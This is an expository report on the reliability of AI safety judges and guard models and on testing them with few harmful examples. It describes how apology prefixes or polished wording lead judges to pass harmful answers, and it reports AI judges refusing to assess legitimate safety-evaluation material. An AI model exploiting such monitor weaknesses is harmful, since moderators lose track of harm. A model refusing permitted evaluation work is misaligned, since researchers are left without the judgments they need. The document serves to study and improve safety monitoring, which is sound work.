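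Getting a trained judge back from the organisation that holds the material can also be difficult. A language model can memorise passages from its training data and repeat them, so a judge fine-tuned on secret documents might reveal parts of them to anyone who used it. For images, Mai and colleagues note that guidance in both Britain and the United States treats data that can be converted into an illegal image the same way as the image itself. Whether this applies to an image generator trained on such images is unsettled. The organisation could avoid much of this risk by keeping the trained judge on its own server and returning only verdicts, but platforms would then have to send it their users' messages. Alternatively, it could use the material only to test the judge. The developer could then take the judge back safely, but would have to improve it by other means, such as a better policy.

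## How reliably do judges assess harmful outputs today?

Published studies give very different estimates of how reliable judges are, even when they test the same model. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (Biskupski and Kleber, 2026) found that verdicts from OpenAI's GPT-4o reached an F1 of 0.96 against a person's labels. *Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) had GPT-4o pick the safer of two answers and found that it agreed with people on only 68% of pairs.

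Most of the gap between these two results probably comes from what the researchers asked GPT-4o to do and whose labels they compared its answers with. GPT-4o is an old model, but its age can't explain the gap.

### Agreement with people

Biskupski and Kleber collected 534 items, of which 416 tested for undesired output such as illegal activity, malicious code or successful jailbreaks. The rest tested factual accuracy and similarity of meaning, so the 0.96 score reflects more than recognising harm. One person labelled every item, about half as good and half as bad. They tried 37 general-purpose models with five styles of prompt, then ran the best 12 on the full collection. GPT-4o, prompted to reason step by step, did best. Several open models with 32 billion parameters or more came close, as did the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5.

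Each judge's verdicts were also stable, agreeing at least 95% of the time when the researchers repeated each test five times. Having a model review its own first verdict usually made the results slightly worse.

This test was fairly easy because the judges had the annotator's criteria and harmful items were as common as harmless ones. Only one person annotated the items, so it is unknown how often a second annotator would have disagreed.

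Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant gave judges a harder task. Specialist annotators wrote 576 prompts, and the researchers paired chatbots' answers to them. Eleven judges from five model families then decided which answer in each pair was safer, or whether the two were tied. The judges' overall agreement with people ranged from 62% to 71%, but agreement varied much more by type of harm.

| Type of harm | Pairs | Agreement, worst judge | Agreement, best judge |
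|---|---|---|---|
| Child sexual abuse | 1,152 | 66% | 78% |
| Toxicity | 428 | 64% | 70% |
| Sexually explicit content | 484 | 47% | 73% |
| Misinformation | 131 | 50% | 61% |
| Self-harm | 108 | 47% | 59% |

Some of this disagreement arises because the annotators and judges received different instructions. The annotators had training, a detailed rubric and many examples, but the judges had none of these. When two answers were equally safe, the researchers encouraged annotators to choose the better one but instructed the judges to answer "tie". A judge that followed its instructions perfectly would therefore often disagree with the annotators on such pairs.

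The task also differs from moderation. A judge that can't decide which of two bad answers is worse may still flag both, so 62–71% is not an estimate of how often a moderation judge is right. The self-harm scores are still worrying because no judge reached 60%, although with only 108 pairs, each score could be off by about nine points.

Fine-tuning a model as a judge does not guarantee better agreement. Biskupski and Kleber tested five specialised models, including Prometheus 2, and all of them did worse on average than the general-purpose Qwen2.5 7B. The two ShieldGemma models performed close to chance. Prometheus 2 beat Qwen only at spotting personal information. The researchers suggest that it did poorly because they asked it for a yes-or-no verdict, a format it was not trained on, and did not supply the reference answers it relies on. Its results may therefore not be due to a lack of harmful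 examples in its training data. Another specialised model, Granite 3 Guardian, beat Qwen in four of the six categories it was designed for.

A guard's score can also drop sharply when the labels come from another source. *GuardEval* (Machlovi, Saleki and colleagues, 2026) merged 13 datasets and tested several guards on about 6,700 of the items. It reports macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for unsafe and safe items. On prompts, OpenAI's moderation service scored 0.64 and Llama Guard 3 scored 0.61. WildGuard scored 0.28, compared with 0.89 on its own test set.

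WildGuard's macro F1 of 0.28 is suspiciously low. A judge that gave the more common answer to every item would score at least 0.33. The same model was run on both test sets, so some of the drop probably comes from incompatible labels or from how the researchers ran it.

The labels are open to dispute. Machlovi and colleagues kept each source's own labels without having anyone review them under a common standard. In the examples they print, a request for Jeff Bezos's home address is labeled safe, while a request for a dictionary of terms about domestic violence is labeled unsafe. A sensible judge could disagree with both labels and be marked wrong.

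### What an apology does to a verdict

Even a judge that usually agrees with people may do so for a bad reason. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant tested this by adding a sentence of apology and refusal to the start of an answer and leaving the rest unchanged. In their example, a chatbot apologises that it can't respond and then writes the requested tweets promoting a conspiracy theory. The judge compared the edited answer with the original. Since the harmful content was identical, the correct verdict was always a tie.

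The researchers scored each judge by subtracting the percentage of pairs in which it preferred the original from the percentage in which it preferred the apology. A score of 0 means no bias. GPT-4 Turbo scored 97, so it called the apologetic version safer almost every time. GPT-4o scored 83 and Claude 3 Haiku 67. Command R scored −49, so it preferred the original more often. Command R Plus was nearly unbiased at −2, yet it was one of the two judges that agreed least with people overall. A judge that answers "tie" too readily could show both low bias and low agreement, so a score near 0 is not enough to show that a judge is reliable.

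Apologies matter less when the two answers also differ in other ways. Adding an apology to every answer from one of two competing chatbots changed that chatbot's win rate by up to 15 percentage points. Swapping the order of the answers had a larger effect, up to 29 points for Claude 3 Haiku. A moderation judge that reads one answer at a time avoids this order bias, but an apology can still sway it. Answer length made little difference, and invented citations tended to make judges rate an answer as less safe.

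A judge can learn to treat an opening apology as a sign of safety because, in ordinary data, answers that open with one are usually safe. Suppose that half of 1,000 answers are safe, and that 80% of the safe ones and 5% of the harmful ones open with an apology. A judge that looks only for the apology gets 875 right, but it passes the 25 harmful answers that open with one and flags the 100 safe, helpful answers that don't. If the test data has the same pattern as the training data, the judge's 87.5% accuracy won't reveal that it relies on apologies.

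Disturbing subjects can mislead a judge in the same way, because texts about suicide or weapons are more likely than most to be labeled "unsafe". These invented cases illustrate the errors such shortcuts can cause.

| Chatbot's answer | What the judge notices | Likely verdict | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs of self-harm, explained to a worried parent | A disturbing subject | Unsafe | Safe |
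| An apology, then a convincing phishing email | A refusal | Safe | Unsafe |
| Confident advice to put all one's savings into a single share | Nothing alarming | Safe | Depends on the policy |

Guards also rely on explicit wording. Karne (2026) found that they miss harmful requests most often when the model they protect would comply (*Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*).

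Using several judges helps only partly. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant built a jury of three models, chosen partly because their biases ran in opposite directions. The jury was less sensitive to superficial features than most single judges, but apologies and answer order still affected its verdicts.

### Judges disagree most about advice

The savings example in the table is the kind of case on which judges agree least. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) compared six judges, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B. GPT-4o mini answered 300 English requests for automated decisions or for advice in regulated fields such as finance, and 56 on violence, crime and other overt harms. Each judge then answered six yes-or-no questions about every response.

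To allow for agreement by luck, the researchers used Krippendorff's alpha,

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ,

where Dₒ is how often the judges disagreed and Dₑ is how often they would have disagreed if someone had shuffled all their answers at random. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

| Question about the response | Advice: raw agreement | Advice: α | Overt harm: raw agreement | Overt harm: α |
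|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it safe? | 74% | −0.04 | 92% | 0.60 |
| Is it helpful? | 90% | 0.19 | 90% | 0.78 |
| Does it give warnings? | 82% | 0.13 | 81% | 0.52 |
| Does it refuse? | 99.8% | 0.40 | 95% | 0.90 |

The judges disagreed 26% of the time on whether advice was safe. The alpha implies that they would have disagreed about 25% of the time if their answers had been shuffled, so knowing one judge's verdict did not help predict another's. On overt harm, they disagreed 8% of the time, compared with about 20% for shuffled answers.

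One dissenting judge can produce a pattern like the one for advice. If five judges called every response safe and the sixth called 80% of them unsafe, raw agreement would be 73% and alpha would be −0.15. Something similar seems to have happened here, as Claude Haiku 4.5 marked most of the advice as unsafe. It explained that a language model should not give such advice in regulated fields, and many regulators and banks might agree. The judges had no rule about such advice, so each effectively applied its own standard.

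The judges agreed more on overt harm, but GPT-4o mini refused most of those requests, so they were often only agreeing that a refusal was safe. That doesn't show that they would agree about a detailed answer to a violent request. None of these responses had human labels either, so the results measure consistency and can't show which judge was right.

Judges were not always consistent with themselves either. When Vishnubhotla and colleagues had GPT-4o mini rewrite each piece of advice in ten ways, Gemini's safety verdicts on different versions of the same advice matched only 78% of the time. Some rewrites made the endorsement stronger or more cautious, though, which could justify a different verdict.

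### When the judge refuses to judge

A judge may also return no verdict. Biskupski and Kleber dropped three of OpenAI's reasoning models, o1, o1-mini and o3-mini, because content filters blocked the harmful texts the models were supposed to assess. Llama 3.3 70B occasionally refused to judge harmful material. The researchers weighted their averages by the number of usable outputs, so a judge's score seems to exclude such refusals rather than count them as errors.

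The problem persists in much newer models. In *AFRIGUARD*, Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026) built a collection of safe and unsafe prompts in English and ten African languages, including Amharic, Hausa and Yoruba. To choose a language model to grade chatbots' responses to these prompts, they tried three candidates and counted the judgements that failed or were blocked.

| Judge | Unsafe prompts, English | Unsafe prompts, African languages | Safe prompts, English | Safe prompts, African languages |
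|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 63% | 71% | 3% | 11% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 5% | 36% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0% | 0% |

The team retried each blocked judgement up to three times, so temporary faults are unlikely to explain these figures. Claude Fable 5 refused so often that the team stopped testing it early to save money, and they chose GPT-5.6 Sol. The figures do not separate refusals by the model from blocks by the provider's filter. A developer would need to know which occurred, because a provider may be willing to relax a filter for a legitimate customer, but a trained refusal is harder to remove.

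Gemini's results are the hardest to compare across languages because it blocked seven times as many judgements on unsafe prompts in African languages as in English. Any comparison of the remaining verdicts would therefore use different kinds of prompts in each language.

Leaving out answers that the judge refuses to assess can badly distort the measured rate of harmful answers. Suppose a chatbot answers 100 unsafe prompts and 20 of the answers are harmful. If the judge refuses to assess 60 answers, including 18 of the harmful ones, the developer sees 2 harmful answers out of 40 and reports a rate of 5% instead of 20%. Counting each of the judge's refusals as an "unsafe" verdict doesn't solve this, because the judge may be reacting to the user's prompt rather than the chatbot's answer. A chatbot that correctly declined an unsafe prompt would then be penalised.

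Azime and colleagues found that chatbots often responded to unsafe prompts in African languages with text that was garbled, incomplete or irrelevant. A judge can also mistake such a response for a refusal, because it doesn't help anyone do harm. The researchers therefore had GPT-5.6 Sol give separate ratings for how each response handled safety and for the quality of its language.

How much this matters depends on the chatbot. GPT-5.6 Luna's responses in African languages scored 86 out of 100 for linguistic quality, while the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B scored 8. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) looked for the same problem in xAI's Grok models in ten languages, including Swahili and Javanese, and found that only 2.2% of responses came from a failure to understand the prompt.

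Human reviewers agreed with 87% to 96% of GPT-5.6 Sol's verdicts in Amharic, Swahili and Yoruba, depending on the language and the question. The reviewers accepted or rejected the judge's existing verdicts, which usually produces more agreement than labelling from scratch. Nobody checked the verdicts in the other seven languages this way.

### Which errors would more harmful examples cure?

More examples would probably help most with languages in which a judge has had little training. Azime and colleagues found that nearly half of the guard models scored an F1 of 53% or less when separating safe prompts from unsafe ones in African languages. They then trained a classifier with 270 million parameters on their own data, and it was competitive with models up to 30 times larger. Their refusal detector scored above 90, while an existing one with no training in African languages scored below 70.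 Both results somewhat overstate the new models' performance because the training and test data came from the same process, but the existing tools clearly lacked examples in these languages.

The variety of training examples seems to affect a guard's reliance on shortcuts more than their number does. Karne fine-tuned the guard model Qwen3Guard in several ways, each time setting the threshold so that the guard flagged 1% of ordinary harmless prompts. On harmful test requests that the protected model would have answered, the original guard had a recall of 24%. Training it on 450 more harmful requests, along with ordinary harmless ones, raised this to 42%. Training it on varied versions of the same 450 requests, along with equally varied harmless ones, raised it to 89%. The guard trained on varied requests also did better on 24 benchmarks it had not trained on, with an average recall of 55%,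 compared with 44% for the original guard and 46% for the one trained without added variety.

A language model wrote the variations, which could help a developer who has only a few hundred harmful examples. But training also made the guard wrongly flag more of the safe questions in XSTest, which contain alarming words. The original guard flagged 0.4% of them, compared with 9% after the varied training and 14% after the ordinary training.

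Karne tried to fix this by adding 1,350 safe questions that resemble harmful ones to the ordinary training set, but recall fell to 4%. If a style of writing appears only in the safe examples, a guard can learn to pass anything written in that style. It worked better to add harmless questions with alarming words, written in the same range of styles as the harmful ones, and to penalise the guard for changing its scores on harmless text. This cut false alarms on the alarming-word questions to 5% while keeping recall at 88%.

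A similar fix might work for the apology problem. A developer could add apologies to some of the harmful answers already in the training set, so that an apology no longer predicts a safe label. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant made such answers to test their judges but did not train any judges on them. To stop a judge reacting to disturbing subjects, the developer mostly needs harmless texts about those subjects, and such texts are legal and easy to find.

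More examples help much less when people disagree about what counts as harm. Machlovi and colleagues fine-tuned a Gemma model on GuardEval's training data, and it scored 0.83 on the GuardEval prompts, 0.19 higher than OpenAI's moderation service. On five outside test sets, its average lead was only 0.08. Some of its lead on GuardEval evidently came from learning how GuardEval's sources label prompts, including labels that many people would dispute.

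Advice in regulated fields is the clearest case. Claude Haiku 4.5 could not learn from another 10,000 examples of investment tips whether a particular bank allows its chatbot to give them. Somebody at the bank has to decide, then write the decision into the judge's policy or label the examples to match.

The judge's refusals have little to do with a lack of harmful examples either. The quickest fix is usually to switch models, as Azime and colleagues did.

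### Do these judges measure harm at all?

Some researchers doubt that agreement with people, however high, shows that a judge is measuring the right thing. In *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) base their criticism on the social sciences' distinction between reliability and validity. A measurement is reliable if repeating it gives the same result, and valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure. For example, bathroom scales that always read five kilos too high are reliable but not valid.

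They first question the human labels used to justify language-model judges. Researchers usually show that a judge agrees with people, but those people have often worked from vague criteria that each of them interpreted differently. If the labels are a poor measure of quality or safety, agreement with them proves little. They cite several papers on summarising text that tested judges on the same benchmark of human ratings but gave the judges different definitions of "fluency", with one giving no definition. For contested subjects such as hate speech, disagreement between annotators can be useful information, which is lost when a judge returns a single confident answer.

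They argue, citing the apology experiment, that safety judges rely on loose stand-ins for safety, such as whether the chatbot refused. A judge may also favour answers from its own model family, which is a risk when a developer uses related models to write the training data and assess the results. The judge's explanations offer little reassurance, because they can be plausible but wrong.

The best reply is that validity depends on the use, as Chehbouni and colleagues accept, and that the evidence is good for some uses. Zhang and colleagues provide such evidence, though they were not responding to this argument. They had GPT-5.2 use a detailed written scale to grade chatbots' responses to openly harmful requests in ten languages. On 300 of the responses, it agreed with two human raters 93–97% of the time about whether the response was safe. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance much as alpha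 does, was between 0.80 and 0.83. On a further 9,450 responses, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro also agreed well with one another, with a kappa of 0.75.

These results address the complaint about vague criteria better than the one about stand-ins. The chatbots handled most requests safely, with failure rates of 2% to 28%, and refusals received the safest grade. A judge that marked every refusal safe and everything else unsafe would probably have agreed with the raters most of the time. Two of the paper's authors did the rating, so they knew the scale far better than outside annotators would. They relied on Google Translate for most of the languages, though native speakers checked three.

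Human moderators who replaced the judge would work from the same contested definitions, so doubts about human labels count against human moderation too. Chehbouni and colleagues themselves see value in judges that spare people from reading traumatic material, if developers test them properly for the task.

Their objection is therefore most serious when someone uses a judge's verdicts to claim that a chatbot is "safe" in general, and weaker when the judge answers a narrow question under written criteria. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant suggest asking narrower questions, such as whether an answer contains misinformation, instead of which answer is safer. Narrow questions still don't work well for things that an answer leaves out. Vishnubhotla and colleagues asked their judges directly about warnings, but when GPT-4o mini predicted someone's credit score in a single confident sentence, Gemini often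 failed to detect that there was no warning. In one case, it rated the Hindi translation unsafe for lacking a warning but rated the English response safe, although neither had one.

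## How can a judge be tested when harmful test cases are few?

A developer who trains a judge without harmful examples still needs some to measure its recall, but a useful test set can be much smaller than a training set.

### How many harmful cases are enough?

Suppose a judge flags all 60 harmful texts in a test. It may still miss others. If its miss rate (the share of harmful texts that it passes) is p, its chance of flagging all 60 is (1 − p)⁶⁰. At a miss rate of 5% that chance is only 4.6%, so a judge that missed 5% or more would be unlikely to do so well. After a test of n cases without a miss, the 95% upper bound on the miss rate is the value of p that solves

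(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the upper bound on the miss rate is about 3/n, or about 5% with 60 cases and 1% with 300.

Most judges will miss some harmful cases. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026), which proposes a judge that can decline to answer, uses an exact version of the bound that also works when a judge makes errors. This version gives the highest error rate at which a judge would still have, say, a 5% chance of doing at least as well as it did on the test. The table applies it to misses.

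| Harmful test cases | Bound with no misses | Bound with 1 miss | Bound with 3 misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 21.6% | 34.4% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 7.7% | 12.4% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% | 2.6% |

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how strongly a test with no failures favours a low rate of harm over one twice as high. The paper is about testing chatbots, but the same arithmetic applies to a judge's misses. If a judge misses none of 60 harmful cases, the result favours a miss rate of 5% over one of 10% by a factor of 26, but 0.5% over 1% by a factor of only 1.35. Favouring 0.5% over 1% by a factor of ten would take 458 cases without a miss.

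A few demanding cases can provide as much evidence as thousands of easy ones. Suppose an unreliable judge would miss a certain case 90% of the time and a reliable judge would miss it 10% of the time. If the judge being tested flags the case, the odds that it is reliable increase ninefold. If it also flags a second, independent case with the same miss rates, the total increase is 81-fold. By Kaur's calculation, a test with miss rates of 0.1% and 0.05% would need about 4,400 cases to provide as much evidence as the first demanding case. But the developer first has to learn the 90% and 10% rates from other judges. Passing such a test also doesn't show what share of real harm the judge would miss.

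### Which harm does the result cover?

The bound on a judge's miss rate holds only for the population the test cases represent. Suppose a judge catches every explicit threat but only half of the veiled ones. A test of 300 explicit threats would put its miss rate below 1%. If 40% of the threats on a platform are veiled, the real miss rate is 20%, and testing the judge on another 3,000 explicit threats wouldn't reveal it.

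The cases also have to be independent, which machine-written variations often aren't. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026), a benchmark of 33 moderation systems, used one set of 8,233 harmful jailbreak prompts that all came from ten requests. A judge that recognises one version of a request tends to recognise the others. *BELLS-O* estimates that this makes the variance of a measured rate about 53 times as large as it would be for independent prompts, so the set gives only about as much precision as 155 independent prompts. The 836 benign prompts in the set all came from a single sentence, and the paper gives no interval for the false positive rate on them.

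### False alarms when harm is rare

Suppose a platform receives a million messages, of which 0.1% are harmful, and its judge has a recall of 95%. The table shows the results at two false positive rates.

| | False positive rate 1% | False positive rate 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful messages flagged (of 1,000) | 950 | 950 |
| Safe messages flagged (of 999,000) | 9,990 | 999 |
| Precision | 9% | 49% |

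Perfect recall would raise the precision in the first column only from 8.7% to 9.1%. Reducing false alarms would raise it far more, and a developer can measure them without any harmful text. The rule of 3/n also applies here, so showing that the false positive rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 safe messages without a false alarm. A test set that is mostly harmful, like the one for Anthropic's nuclear classifier, can't provide this evidence.

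The safe messages should come from the traffic that the judge will handle, because easier messages would make the false-alarm rate look too low. Real traffic also contains some harm, so reviewers have to check which flagged messages are actually safe. Suppose a developer scores 100,000 messages and sets the threshold so that the judge flags 100. If reviewers find that 60 of these are harmful, the other 40 are false alarms, a rate of 0.04%. A developer who assumed that all 100 were false alarms might raise the threshold and miss harmful messages that the judge had been catching.

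Measuring recall from the same traffic takes much more work. In the first column of the table, the judge passes 989,060 messages, including 50 harmful ones. Suppose reviewers read 3,000 of the passed messages at random and find nothing harmful. Up to 0.1% of the passed messages, or 989, could still be harmful, and recall would then be only 49%. To show that recall is at least 90%, the reviewers would have to read about 28,000 passed messages without finding a harmful one. Most developers will therefore need to collect or write harmful cases separately, even though these represent real traffic less well.

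### When the teacher also labels the test

If the teacher model that labeled the training data also labels the test data, the test can overstate the new judge's recall, because harmful texts that the teacher misses are not counted as harmful. Suppose the test contains 1,000 harmful texts. The teacher flags 800 and labels the other 200 safe. The new judge flags 760 of the 800 and none of the 200. Its real recall is 76%, but measured against the teacher's labels it is 760/800, or 95%.

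A judge that caught harmful texts its teacher had missed would also score worse against those labels. If it caught 50 of them, its real recall would rise to 81%, but its measured recall would stay at 95% and the 50 extra catches would count as false alarms.

Chehbouni and colleagues describe the usual way of validating judges as a test of convergent validity, or whether a new measure agrees with an established one. Agreement is weak evidence that the judge is accurate here, because a judge trained on the teacher's labels will share many of the teacher's mistakes.

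A test can favour one family of models even when people have approved every label. In an early run of *BELLS-O*, Ministral 3B, a small Mistral model, caught about 97% of 1,100 harmful requests, far more than its rivals. An uncensored Mistral model had written 380 of those requests. When Waibl and colleagues had another model reword the 380, Ministral's score fell to 94%, while no other system's score changed much. The other 720 requests stayed the same, so Ministral must have missed about 33 more of the 380 after they were reworded. The researchers think it had been detecting traces of a related model's style.

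Selecting test items may introduce a similar bias. Claude Haiku 4.5 filtered the machine-written requests before the researchers approved them. It later caught 77% of those requests and 58% of the others, a gap of almost 20 points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a gap of 12 points, compared with a median of 3 across all the systems. Waibl and colleagues can't rule out that the filter favoured requests that Claude models catch easily. But OpenAI's moderation service, which wasn't used in the selection, had a gap of 10 points, so the filter may not fully explain these gaps.

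### Labels from people and unrelated models

People can label a few hundred test cases by hand, ideally without seeing the teacher's verdicts. Careful labeling can change which judge looks better. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-6 with JEV, a cheap commercial judge that returns only a verdict and probabilities. In one test, the judges had to decide whether answers agreed with the evidence supplied. On 240 of these answers, JEV made 30 errors and GPT-6 made 32, according to the official labels. A team member then rechecked every answer that either judge had supposedly got wrong, without seeing the labels or the verdicts. With the corrected labels, JEV had 10 errors and GPT-6 had 4.

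This kind of recheck misses any error that both judges share with the official label, because nothing marks that item for review. A developer should therefore also recheck a random sample of the items on which the judges and the label agree. Having two people independently label some of the same items also helps, since frequent disagreement between them suggests that the policy is unclear.

Models unrelated to the teacher can help with labelling, but different models make many of the same mistakes. On 350 difficult pairs of answers, JEV made 75 errors and GPT-6 made 24. If their errors had been independent, both models would have been wrong on about 5 pairs, but both were wrong on 15. Some items are presumably hard for every model, and people need to label at least those.

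### How BELLS-O tests judges of responses

Testing a judge of responses requires responses that are actually harmful, and existing datasets contain few of them. Waibl and colleagues therefore built their own set:

1. They took 1,000 harmful requests, 100 in each of ten categories such as self-harm and cybercrime, and 300 benign ones. Some were hand-written, some came from existing datasets, and a model wrote the rest.
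2. The uncensored Mistral model answered them all. For the harmful requests, its instructions told it to be as harmful as possible.
3. An older model from outside the comparison reworded the answers to hide the Mistral model's style.
4. One researcher read 20 pairs of request and answer in each harmful category, 200 in all, to check that they were coherent, harmful and in the right category. The team also confirmed all 300 benign pairs by hand.

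If all 200 checked pairs were correct, up to 1.5% of the harmful labels could still be wrong, by the same 3/n rule. The researchers didn't check whether the harmful advice would work, so a good score on the weapons category doesn't show that a judge can tell a working protocol from nonsense. Access to the dataset is gated because it contains real harmful answers.

The table shows how some of the systems did on these answers.

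| System | Type | Recall | 95% interval for recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3B | General-purpose | 96.1% | 94.7–97.1% | 6.9% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict setting | Guard | 95.8% | 94.4–96.9% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | General-purpose | 95.4% | 93.9–96.5% | 0.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | General-purpose | 94.6% | 93.0–95.8% | 0.2% |
| PolyGuard-Qwen | Guard | 94.3% | 92.7–95.6% | 0.3% |
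| Llama Guard 4 | Guard | 82.3% | 79.8–84.5% | 2.7% |
| OpenAI's moderation service | Classifier | 69.9% | 67.0–72.7% | 0.7% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | Guard | 18.0% | 15.7–20.5% | 0.0% |

The top five systems don't differ significantly in recall, so speed may matter more in choosing among them. In moderation, specialised systems were typically about five times faster than general-purpose models. Ministral's first place is somewhat suspect because a related model wrote the answers. The researchers could check that the rewording had worked on requests by comparing machine-written ones with others, but every answer was machine-written, so they had to assume that the rewording had worked on answers too.

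Qwen3Guard raised no false alarms on the 300 benign answers, but its true false positive rate could be as high as 1.3%. (This is slightly more than 3/n because the interval is two-sided.) On a platform where 0.1% of answers are harmful, its precision could therefore be anywhere from 7% to 100%. Narrowing this range would require more benign answers, since the judge would mostly give the same verdicts if it were retested on the same 300.

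The test also leaves out borderline cases, which probably makes Qwen3Guard's strict setting look better than it would in real use. This setting counts anything the model labels "controversial" as harmful, so it would presumably flag some borderline but permitted answers. Without it, recall falls to 88.8%. Benign items can also be much harder to classify than the ones in this test. In the researchers' jailbreak tests, the median false positive rate on harmless requests put inside jailbreak-style wording was 14% for general-purpose models and 50% for dedicated detectors.

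### Matched pairs and held-out harms

A developer with only 60 harmful cases can learn more from them by writing a safe counterpart to each. For example, a pair might consist of two urgent emails from a bank about a suspicious payment, one asking the customer to call the number on their card and the other asking them to reply with their password. The judge gets the pair right only if it passes the first email and flags the second. A judge that flags every urgent email from a bank would have perfect recall but get no pairs right, and a judge that guesses at random would get a quarter of them right.

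Both halves of a pair should come from the same source, or a judge might tell them apart by style, as T3 may have done with tweets and chatbot instructions. A judge could also separate many of the harmful and benign answers in *BELLS-O* by tone or subject alone. The same model wrote both kinds, but it wrote the harmful answers under instructions to be harmful and the benign ones, which dealt with everyday subjects, under its normal instructions.

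A developer can estimate how a judge will handle an unforeseen kind of harm by leaving a whole category out of training and testing on it. For example, they could train on every category except self-harm, measure recall on self-harm, and repeat this for each of the other categories. If recall is 95% on familiar categories but averages 60% on the ones left out, 60% is the better estimate of recall on a new harm. Even that may be too high, because the base model's pretraining data probably included text about self-harm.

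Even without retraining, results by category can reveal weaknesses that don't show in the average. Llama Guard 4 caught 82% of the harmful answers in *BELLS-O*, but only 43% of those about cheating, plagiarism, spam and similar dishonesty. With 100 cases per category, the 43% figure could be off by about 10 points, which is far too little to explain the gap. A developer with only ten cases per category could easily have missed the gap.

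### Sending uncertain cases to people

A judge can pass a message to a human reviewer when its confidence is low. Li and colleagues tested a similar arrangement with GPT-6 in place of the human reviewer, and left a final human review for future work. They used JEV's verdict if its probability was at least 0.9, and GPT-6's verdict otherwise. Of 1,610 pairs of answers, 31.5% went to GPT-6, including 85% of the pairs JEV would have got wrong. The combination was right 93.4% of the time, compared with 90.9% for JEV alone and 92.5% for GPT-6 alone, and it cost 41% as much as GPT-6 alone. Most of these pairs tested general quality or correctness, not moderation.

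The study also shows how to choose the threshold from about 100 labelled cases. The researchers were willing to lose up to two percentage points of accuracy compared with GPT-6. Picking the cheapest threshold that met this limit on the labelled cases was unreliable. In simulations, the loss on other cases exceeded two points 40–50% of the time. Their safer rule requires

d̄ − 1.645 × s/√n ≥ −0.02.

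Each case scores 1 if the combination is right and GPT-6 is wrong, −1 if the reverse is true, and 0 otherwise. In the formula, d̄ is the average of these scores, s is their standard deviation and n is the number of cases. On one set of 100 pairs, a threshold of 0.9 lost exactly two points, which the simple rule would accept. The left side of the safer rule's formula came to −4.3 points, so that rule chose 0.95 instead. In the simulations, the safer rule reduced the chance of exceeding the limit to about 5%.

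The rule also worked in a live test on 570 new pairs, where JEV alone was 14 points less accurate than GPT-6. JEV and GPT-6 together matched GPT-6's accuracy exactly, but only because the rule sent 74% of the pairs to GPT-6. JEV was uncertain about so many pairs that it would have saved human reviewers only about a quarter of the work.

Escalation can't correct errors that the judge makes with confidence. JEV's confident verdicts were wrong 7.9% of the time when the worse of two answers was written more elaborately, compared with 1.5% when the better answer was. Polished, well-organised harmful text might fool a moderation judge in the same way.

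Suppose a judge handles a million messages, of which 1,000 are harmful. It confidently flags 650 of these, confidently passes 50, and sends the other 300 to reviewers along with 5,000 safe messages. At 30 seconds per message, the reviewers need about 44 hours. If they recognise 90% of the harmful messages they read, overall recall is 92%. Even perfect reviewers couldn't raise it above 95%, because they never see the 50 that the judge passed.

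A judge can have a low error rate on the cases it decides itself and still miss harmful messages. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* sets an upper bound on that error rate, which makes sense when right and wrong verdicts are both common. In moderation, though, a judge that confidently passed every message would be wrong here only on the 0.1% of messages that are harmful. The developer therefore needs a separate bound on the error rate for harmful messages, based on harmful test cases.

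A developer can also use those same test cases to check the whole arrangement, by mixing them into the messages that the judge receives and counting how many the judge flags, how many reach the reviewers, and how many of those the reviewers recognise. The developer can add real harmful messages that reviewers find to later tests, but should keep the original cases. The judge selected the real messages for review because its confidence was low, so a test made up only of them would include no harmful messages that the judge had passed with high confidence.
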